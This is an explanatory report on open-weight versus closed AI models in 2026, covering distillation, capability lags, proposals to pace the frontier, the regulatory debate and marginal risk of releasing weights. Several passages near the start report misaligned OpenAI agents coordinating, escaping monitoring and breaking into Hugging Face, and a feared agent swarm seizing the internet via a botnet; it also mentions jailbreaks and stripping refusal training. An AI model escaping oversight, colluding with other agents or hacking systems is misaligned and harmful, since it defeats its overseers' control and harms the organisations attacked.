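Alexander thinks the danger of AI takeover from open-weight models would be limited even if only closed developers learned to align their models. He estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones and expects the gap to persist. Aligned closed models would have those six months to warn people, prepare defences and work out a strategy, and would keep an advantage afterwards.

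Most of the lag estimates described earlier are between three and seven months, so six is reasonable but slightly generous. The assumption that closed models are aligned is much less certain, as METR's review shows. Alexander, who has said that nobody yet knows how to align AI, makes it only for the sake of argument. If the leading models are misaligned, people get no trustworthy adviser from the lead, and the danger arrives six months earlier.

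Even a good warning helps only if people act on it. OpenAI had about nine weeks between the first message from one agent to others and the break-in at Hugging Face. Despite the agents' messages, an outage and an alert from its own monitoring, it did not notice the escape until several days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Thousands of organisations that have never seen such an attack would find it harder to prepare.

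Defenders also need access to the better models. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected partners allowed the kind of preparation Alexander has in mind. Hugging Face, by contrast, couldn't get a leading closed model to help during its emergency. A six-month lead is valuable if developers use it to equip defenders, but much less so if the best models stay inside the labs or refuse security work.

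In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would reach the same ability between July 2027 and April 2028. The leading labs would need working defences against such a swarm well before anyone could use that lag to prepare for open-weight models.

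### How distillation changes a slowdown

Whether the leaders can slow down safely depends partly on how much the followers learn from them. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader when the leader halves its speed. A follower that depends entirely on distillation is always at the level the leader had reached six months earlier, while one that develops its models independently continues at its old speed. The table gives each lab's ability in months of progress at the leader's original speed, counted from the leader's level when it slows down.

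| Months after the slowdown | Leader | Dependent follower | Independent follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 18 | 9 | 6 | 12 |

When the leader slows down, the dependent follower also slows after a delay and never overtakes it, while the independent follower catches up after a year and then leads. If the leader stopped completely, both followers would catch up in six months, but only the independent one would then move ahead. So a leader that pauses will lose its advantage to either kind of follower.

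Real followers are somewhere in between, because distillation helps them but is not their only source of progress. If the leading labs slowed down, the followers would probably slow somewhat too, but still narrow the gap.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that labs agree on limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI development continues. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

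OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. If $q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability a pre-trained model gives to the actual next token in a text of $n$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave each a probability of 0.2 would have a perplexity of 5.

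Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which provides much of a model's ability, and because labs could game it. A limit would also encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

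This objection is especially serious for followers. A lab that fine-tunes its model on Claude's answers can make it much better at coding without changing the perplexity of the pre-trained model underneath. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If this held for closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. But some of the improvement may have come from distilling ever better closed models. If those stopped improving, open-weight models might progress more slowly under a cap than Ivanov's figure suggests.

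Amodei's plan has three parts: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has already committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei rejects a complete pause and believes coordinated pacing could give developers time without giving up the American lead. He hopes to gain a year or two for alignment work, but in the table an independent follower needs only 12 months to catch up with a leader moving at half speed.

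Amodei would also keep controls on chip exports to China. If these halved the independent follower's speed as well, it would stay six months of progress behind. But as Lambert argues, chip shortages make distillation more attractive, so the controls might lead an independent follower to depend on distilling the leader's models. Without effective controls or an agreement that includes China, a slowdown of a year or two would use up most or all of the lead.

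Leading labs could instead keep their best models private, so that followers that depend on distillation could not learn from them. But this would not prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, where a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. To reduce that risk, a lab has to slow the development and internal testing of its models until it can contain them.

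## Closed and open developers as heroes and villains

Much of the public argument about open and closed models is about the character of the companies that make them. Some people see closed labs as responsible guardians of a dangerous technology, while others see them as monopolists who use safety arguments to shut out rivals. Open developers are praised for spreading power and knowledge, or condemned as copiers who spread dangerous tools. All four views were prominent in July 2026, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and American officials began discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

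### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI were not among them but signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A later copy on Microsoft's website lists more than 200 signatories, but not Anthropic.

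The signatories ask the American government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Writing less than two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

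The letter also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, while accepting that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns". It does not specify which efforts are unlawful. That vagueness probably made it easier for OpenAI, which complains about distillation, to sign alongside companies that practise it.

### Closed labs as guardians

Dario Amodei makes the fullest case for this view. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, possibly in secret, in which case it hardly matters who publishes weights. He also worries about misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open weights may be riskier because developers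 can't monitor or withdraw them. He wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he rejects the idea that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The signatories were a little more careful, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they never mentioned biology, which is Amodei's best example. A model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population against it could take years. The signatories also want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release.

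Huang and Amodei had been arguing about this for over a year. In June 2025 Huang said that companies that want AI to be safe should develop it publicly, not "in a dark room". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had called for a national transparency standard covering all developers, including Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). That August, Amodei called open source a "red herring", arguing that language models are opaque even to people who hold the weights (also reported by Fortune). Each has a point. Most of the subliminal learning experiments described earlier used open-weight models, which supports Huang's claim that outsiders can find problems. But if researchers find a flaw in a model people have already downloaded, nobody can make those people install a repaired version.

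Anthropic's emphasis changed during 2026. Its February accusations were mainly about copying, and it treated missing safeguards as one consequence. In July Amodei still considered open weights "far less relevant" than the Chinese state's backing for the labs. By late September Anthropic was arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic had a new danger to report, since GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks that GLM-5.2 could not, and Amodei had named misuse as a concern before GLM-5.3's release. Both facts weigh against the suspicion that the company was trying one argument after another.

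Outsiders can check whether closed labs stop misuse. Far.ai's jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini show that the portrayal of closed labs as guardians is more accurate for some than for others. Safety tests can't settle whether a lab's leaders deserve so much power, because that is a judgment of character.

### Closed labs as monopolists

Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by keeping competitors out. The accusation is older than the dispute over Chinese models. CSET quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who complained that companies that would "prefer not to have to compete with open source" were exaggerating the dangers to get governments to require licences.

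Lambert (2026) made the charge against Anthropic in *6 months to live for open models*, writing, "Distillation is largely a regulatory capture campaign at this point". He argued that Anthropic had combined its accusations with policy recommendations while publishing little technical evidence, and that it would gain a great deal if the government banned the Chinese developers it accused. He added that if Anthropic's models were as powerful as it claimed, it should have been able to secure its own API.

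The last point is somewhat weaker now, because Anthropic reported in September that new defences had sharply reduced what distillers obtain. Lambert also wrote that Anthropic was "effectively" asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Two weeks later, Amodei denied wanting one. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would do little against criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

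That doesn't fully answer the charge. In June Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. If testers judged a model by what it could do after someone had removed its refusal training, a very capable open-weight model might never pass. Anthropic could then get something close to a ban on the best open-weight models without asking for one. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander noticed a similar gap. Amodei praised only models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. But the tests would apply to Anthropic's models too, and Amodei would exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities.

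David Sacks, an AI investor and White House adviser, used Kimi K3 to argue more broadly against regulation. He pointed out that it led a ranking for front-end coding and scored near the frontier elsewhere, while America was "tying itself in knots" over data centres and approvals for new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, blaming controls driven partly by "companies seeking regulatory capture". K3's coding scores were real, but it did less than half as well as the leading American models at building exploits. Neither result shows how much a safety test would slow an American lab.

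People can read a company's proposals and work out which rivals they would exclude. It is much harder to tell whether its executives sincerely fear the dangers they describe, and even a sincere executive can propose a rule that mainly helps the company.

### Open weights and the concentration of power

According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Alexander describes the choice as between "free yeomen", who own the land they farm, and "corporate serfs", who farm someone else's.

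If AI comes to do much of the work in the economy, a business that rents its AI will depend on the provider for almost everything it does. The provider can raise prices, forbid certain uses, read the requests or cancel the account. A government can also pressure three or four providers far more easily than thousands of separate model owners. Competition among closed labs helps, but few companies can afford to train a leading model, and those few may adopt the same restrictions. A business with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever any lab decides. Businesses that never download a model benefit too, because a closed lab that treats them badly can lose them to an open alternative. This protection is only as good as the best open-weight model, so it survives if open models trail closed ones by a few months, but not if they trail by many years.

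Kimi K3 shows both the strength and the limits of the argument. On the day Moonshot released the weights, one online marketplace offered the model from seven providers, so customers no longer had to rely on Moonshot. Yet Willison (2026) noted that most of the seven charged about the same price for input, $3 per million tokens. Moonshot also kept some control through its licence, under which hosting businesses need a separate agreement if their revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Few people can run a model with 2.8 trillion weights themselves, so most users can choose a host but still depend on one.

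The main reply is that open release also frees people who accept no limits. A lab's power to refuse customers looks oppressive when used against a legitimate business, but it also stops criminals, and open weights remove it in both cases. The business may save money or avoid an unfair restriction, while an attacker may harm thousands of people who had no say in the release. Equal access to weights also doesn't give everyone equal power, because an authoritarian government can run far more copies of the same model than its critics can.

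The reply is weak for models that can't do serious harm, and the case for openness there is strong. For more dangerous models, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* offers a compromise in which the best models stay closed for several months before similar open-weight models appear. Lambert considers this an "incredibly safe equilibrium." It preserves most of the protection against monopoly, as long as defenders can use those months to prepare.

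Researchers can measure whether open weights lower prices or help defenders without judging the publisher's motives, and generosity is often a poor explanation for a release. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in July, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives a commercial reason for Moonshot's decision to publish K3 in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot is short of chips, and publishing the model lets other companies' data centres serve it and spread its influence.

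### Dean Ball on "AI communism"

Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump White House before joining OpenAI, attacked the hopeful view of open weights in a widely read post about Kimi K3 (reproduced in Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*). Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in AI infrastructure. He wrote that a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", which he described as "a dystopian hellscape" where the state provides AI as a public service.

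Lambert agrees that open weights reduce the closed labs' profits and slow the frontier, but he welcomes this because it gives society more time and spreads power more widely. Ball's argument that lower profits would lead to state provision is less convincing. Companies often give away software that supports another part of their business, as Google does with Android. Mowshowitz raises this objection himself, though he doubts that the approach would pay for AI at today's level of spending. Moonshot already earns money from subscriptions, its API and agreements with large hosts.

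Ball also predicted that the administration would discourage companies from using Chinese models with vague warnings about their risks. Critics treated this as OpenAI's plan to get rid of a competitor. Within days, reports emerged that officials were considering an outright ban, which Ball opposed. Another source described a push to publicise possible security flaws in Chinese models. The forecast was therefore fairly accurate, and knowing who employed Ball did not help in judging it. Ball has since said that hostile replies made it impossible to keep testing ideas in public as before.

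### Open developers as copiers

American officials mostly cast Chinese labs as the villains. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of overseas models "stealing from our great companies" and said Chinese models contained "watermarks" of American ones. Mowshowitz emphasises the danger of open-weight models more than the copying, under the heading "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

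His own estimates are much milder than the heading. He put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10% and the chance that it would prove a serious mistake at about 2%. He thought K3 was "somewhat distilled" but that distillation was far from the whole explanation for its ability. Gavin Leech, whom he quotes, guessed that 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from Claude and 25% from tuning the model to benchmarks. Ball and Lambert both rejected the idea that copying explained K3's ability.

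The accusation of copying and the warning about danger also need separate evidence. A lab could build an excellent hacking model without using anyone else's outputs, and a model trained on stolen answers might be harmless. Server records can show that a lab distilled Claude, but finding out what the lab's model will do for an attacker requires testing it. Calling the lab a mere copier is a claim about its talent, and DeepSeek's success in training R1-Zero to reason without another model's reasoning traces is evidence against that claim.

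### Who stands to gain

Every side has a commercial interest in which story people believe.

| Group | Examples | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | Anthropic, OpenAI | Strong open-weight models reduce what they can charge |
| Open developers | Moonshot, Z.ai | Published weights win users and put other companies' chips to work |
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Wider use of AI sells more chips |
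| Hosting firms | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | They can sell access to models they didn't pay to train |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Their start-ups can build on cheaper models |
| Software companies | Box, Notion, ServiceNow | They can cut costs and switch suppliers |

Huang openly says that "Free AI should be great for chips." Lambert (2026) writes in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that Nvidia also wants to avoid depending on a few large customers that might design their own chips. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and Huang promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that users could still choose other companies' chips. A senior figure at a leading AI company told the Financial Times that Huang wants models to become interchangeable so that Nvidia "retains the prime position in the value chain" (Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's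 Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)). If so, open weights could spread control over models but leave much of the power with Nvidia.

The commentators have interests as well. Ball works for OpenAI, Sacks invests in AI, and Lambert's publication, Interconnects, signed the open letter.

A speaker's interest in a claim makes their statement weaker evidence for it, but does not make the claim false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. A neutral expert who would make it 90% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it were false, raises its probability from 50% to 90%. A company that profits from the claim might make it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The company's statement would still raise the probability, but only from 50% to $0.95/(0.95+0.80)$, or about 54%.

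The sensible response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. Other testers could check Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 by running the model, and Irregular also found it unusually capable for an open-weight model. Anthropic's counts of fraudulent accounts are much harder to check because only Anthropic has the full records.

### Companies that fit more than one story

OpenAI warned Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models, then signed the letter defending them. By then it had published open weights of its own. Three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with leading hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company can reasonably support open weights in general and object to particular models, but doing both makes it hard to describe simply as a guardian of safety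 or a champion of openness.

Z.ai, which American agencies accuse of copying, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given such a reason before. Mistral was among the first to sign the letter, but less than three months later it kept the weights of its Large 4 model private. Anthropic, the best-known company that didn't sign, has worked with the research company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

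American labs also copy one another. Musk has admitted that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models. SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business, and OpenAI both signed the letter warning about unlawful extraction.

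## Whether distillation without permission should be restricted

People who want governments to restrict unauthorised distillation argue that it passes on abilities that matter for national security without the teacher model's safeguards, and that it weakens controls on chip exports. They also have to show that a government could reduce it without unacceptable drawbacks. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills and the Trump administration had threatened sanctions, but there was no sign that any law aimed at distillation had passed.

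### The argument for restriction

The Chinese military already uses Chinese labs' models. CNAS describes an army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan that worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But the army would presumably use Chinese models even if their makers hadn't distilled American ones, so the military argument for restricting distillation depends on how much worse those models would be without it. Toner testified that public information doesn't settle this, and that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up.

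Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Epoch AI's estimates show no such fall, with an average lag of three months until late 2025 and four months in early 2026. UK AISI did find that the lag in hacking had shrunk, but Anthropic's filters leave distillers fewer examples of hacking to copy than of any other skill.

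Distillation increases the danger of misuse mainly by making the student model more capable. The argument about safeguards is weaker than it seems, because anyone can cheaply remove the refusal training from an open-weight model. An equally capable Chinese model trained without Claude's answers would be no safer.

Chip controls are meant to preserve an American advantage in computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. A lab that trains on Claude's answers benefits from American chips without importing any. But it still needs its own chips to train and run the student model, so CNAS wants to keep the chip controls. Distillation evidently hasn't freed Moonshot from the need for chips. The company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a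 year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### What companies can do themselves

A provider's simplest remedy is to enforce its terms of service by closing accounts. Lambert writes in Interconnects that, before the Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent company that had lost access this way. Closing accounts does little to stop a distiller who can buy more. CNAS found that one Chinese reseller lists bans among its ordinary business expenses.

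Providers look for distillers by checking what customers ask for, who they appear to be, where their requests come from and how they behave over time. Thousands of accounts that send similar prompts and all switch to a new model on its release day would look suspicious. But a distiller can spread requests across several companies, so each sees only a fraction. Cloud companies that resell models also promise customers privacy, which can stop them from passing evidence to the model's developer.

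CNAS therefore recommends a shared database of hashes, short codes that let companies see that they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing some information through the Frontier Model Forum by April 2026, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Their lawyers worry that closer cooperation between competitors would break antitrust law. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had talked only cautiously about ways of spotting distillation and had not yet discussed countermeasures.

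Developers can also withhold a model's reasoning traces or show only summaries. This reduces what a distiller gains, as Anthropic's experiment with summarised traces showed, but doesn't eliminate it. Honest customers also lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

Anthropic is working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training. This is difficult because a clear, correct solution to a programming problem helps a student model for much the same reasons that it helps a customer. Stricter detection could also harm customers. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would flag legitimate ones.

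There is some evidence that the defences work. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, and a person familiar with the matter told reporters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This is the first sign from the Chinese side that fits Anthropic's claims about its new defences. But it is only one anonymous account, and on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion weights.

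### What the American government had done by December 2026

Michael Kratsios's White House memo of 23 April set out plans but imposed no penalties. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the government would tell companies about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that in July Kratsios distinguished "legitimate AI distillation", which produces smaller models, from "large-scale, covert industrial distillation".

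The main bill against distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which two Republican representatives introduced on 15 April. It would have the State Department identify and publicly name foreign organisations that extract the abilities of closed American models. The government could then freeze their assets or put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology (FDD Action, 2026, which supports the bill). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It had apparently gone no further by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

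Two other bills would help companies defend themselves. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced on 23 July, would exempt them from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks or jointly delay a dangerous model (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The AI Cyber Defense Act, from October, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing foreign distillation. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes ordinary sharing among open developers (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

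The administration has threatened more restrictions than it has imposed. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding the firms to the Entity List in June, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The case against DeepSeek concerned its support for China's military and intelligence services, not distillation (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*). A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale.

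The restrictions that took effect in November applied to chips. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The department also added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List because they might divert chips to unauthorised users (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)).

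Z.ai's experience suggests that an Entity List designation wouldn't stop distillation. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic says Z.ai was distilling Claude in mid-2026. One reason is that the department doesn't treat a model's answers, or cloud computing in general, as goods that need an export licence. CNAS wants Congress to change this by passing another bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

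### What existing law forbids

Distilling a model against its provider's terms is a breach of contract, as Toner told the senators. The provider can close the account and sue, but it would struggle to collect damages from a company in China that had used false names.

Trade-secret law might also apply. Toner suggests that if distillation lets a lab recreate a competitor's training data, it could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. But providers sell their models' ordinary answers to any customer, so those answers are hard to call secret. A hidden reasoning trace that someone tricked the model into revealing is more plausibly a trade secret. Just Security says it is unclear whether extracted outputs qualify, and suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, may fit better because the distillers used false credentials. Prosecutors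 would struggle to enforce either law against people in China.

Copyright protects a provider even less. American copyright generally requires a human author, so text written entirely by a model may have no copyright. Some American officials call distilling a competitor's model theft, but the Fudan article notes that there is no clear precedent on whether it infringes intellectual property.

The accusation also opens American labs to a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained on other people's writing without permission. Just Security replies that American courts can deal with the writers' complaints, while the Chinese labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts and may pass what they learn to the military. Those differences are a reason for the government to treat the cases differently, but they don't make the American labs' conduct any fairer to the writers.

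### Sanctions and the case against them

Just Security proposes escalating in three steps. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then declare a national emergency, stop American cloud companies from selling the listed labs computing power for training, and freeze the assets of individuals and account resellers involved in the distillation campaigns. If the campaigns continued, the government would freeze the assets of the labs and of companies they own. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it.

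CNAS also wants an emergency order, but would start by freezing the assets of resellers and barring American companies from providing AI services to the labs. This would target distillation more directly than an Entity List designation, because it would ban American companies from supplying their models' answers to the labs. Providers would still have to recognise when a lab was using false accounts.

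China could retaliate and do considerable harm to the United States. On 9 September, its Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral and common technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Just Security worries most about minerals, because the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little in reserve.

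The ministry is right that the technique is common, but in alleging a double standard it ignores whether the model's developer gave permission. The Fudan article cites the American company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had published for others to use, which isn't distillation and isn't comparable to opening fake accounts. Musk's admission about xAI and OpenAI is a better example of American companies doing what Washington condemns.

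Lambert would punish the use of fake accounts and tricks without restricting distillation itself. He expects Chinese labs to keep distilling regardless of American law, while academics and small companies in the West avoid anything legally doubtful. Even a law that didn't mention open models could expose users of Chinese ones to legal risk, and he thinks replacing those models would take at least six months. Kratsios's distinction between legitimate and covert distillation partly addresses this objection, but a public list of offenders might deter companies from using the listed labs' models.

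Toner accepts that distillation is a serious problem but warns against measures aimed at it alone. Staff who look for distillers could instead look for Chinese hackers who use American models, and stolen weights would give a rival far more than distilled answers would. She favours antitrust guidance and sharing threat intelligence, which would also help against other kinds of misuse.

TechCrunch reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed in September 2026 that American open-weight labs distil as well. This could give American companies a domestic alternative to Kimi or GLM. But the US government would find it harder to object when Chinese labs distil without permission, unless the American labs had permission from the companies whose models they used.

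### Would a cut-off make Chinese labs stronger?

The investor Kevin Xu argues that distillation keeps Chinese labs behind. In Lambert's account, labs that rely on American models never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off would give American companies a short-term advantage but might create stronger competitors later. The Fudan article similarly predicts a shortage of good training data followed by faster innovation.

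Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, sees the same dependence as a threat. He believes China is choosing to stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost, and will use the savings to overtake American companies once their investment falters. Bessent sounded more like Xu when he said in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

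Neither prediction fits the evidence very well. DeepSeek's success with R1-Zero suggests that access to American models did not stop it from learning to do original work. Harrigan's plan for China would require huge numbers of advanced chips, and the money saved can't easily buy them while export controls last. A cut-off would probably slow the Chinese labs for a while, but it is much harder to predict whether it would make them stronger in the long run.

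### What each measure would protect

Restricting distillation without permission can protect the income of closed labs, preserve the American lead or reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and supporters often speak as if these were the same goal. The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Closed labs' revenue | American lead | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
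| Closing accounts | Helps a little | Helps a little | Almost no effect |
| Detecting distillers and sharing evidence | Helps | Helps somewhat | Helps if it also catches attackers |
| Withholding reasoning traces | Helps | Helps somewhat | Little effect |
| Entity List designation | Little effect | Helps if it limits chips | Little effect |
| Freezing labs' assets | Could help a lot | Uncertain | Little effect, or harmful |
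| Distillation by American open-weight labs | Harms | Helps open-weight models only | Little effect, or harmful |
| Joint limits on releasing dangerous models | Harms at first | Helps | Helps most |

Freezing the assets of Moonshot or Z.ai would push American businesses back towards closed American models. It would do little against criminals, who can ignore sanctions and keep the weights they have already downloaded. It could also end contact between American and Chinese safety researchers, which is why Just Security proposes an exception for talks about AI safety even at the Entity List stage.

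Slower distillation can reduce catastrophic risk by delaying when dangerous abilities become available in open weights. If better defences against distillation added two months to a lag of four to seven months, defenders would have six to nine months to prepare. George Whitesides, the Democratic sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, calls every month of protection "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". That is true only if companies use the month to build them, and none of these measures requires companies to do so.

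Limiting the first release of a dangerous model to trusted partners would do more than restricting distillation, because it keeps the model from attackers as well as distillers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But if several labs have similar models, a distiller needs access to only one of them. The labs would therefore have to agree to limit their releases, and a court might treat that as an illegal restriction of supply.

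The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would allow these agreements. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance and, if challenged, prove that their only purpose was to reduce the risk. These conditions matter because companies could use the same agreement to keep prices high. The measure most likely to reduce catastrophic risk would also cost the labs sales while they waited.

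## How to judge the risk of releasing a model's weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much harm the release would add. Releasing a dangerous model may add little harm if criminals can already download one just as good. A release can even reduce harm if defenders benefit more from the model than attackers do.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

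$$M = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose cyberattacks will do 100 units of harm next year if a model stays private. If its developer releases the weights, attackers will do 20 more units of harm, but defenders who use the model will prevent 5. The marginal risk of the release is then 15 units, and most of the year's 115 units of harm would have happened without it.

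Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to name the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without the model, and show how much risk the model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. They checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that most had not established a marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a chatbot gives useful answers about a pathogen without checking what someone could learn from a search engine.

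The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same approach in its 2024 report on open weights. According to Toh and Jain, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the models and act if they became more capable.

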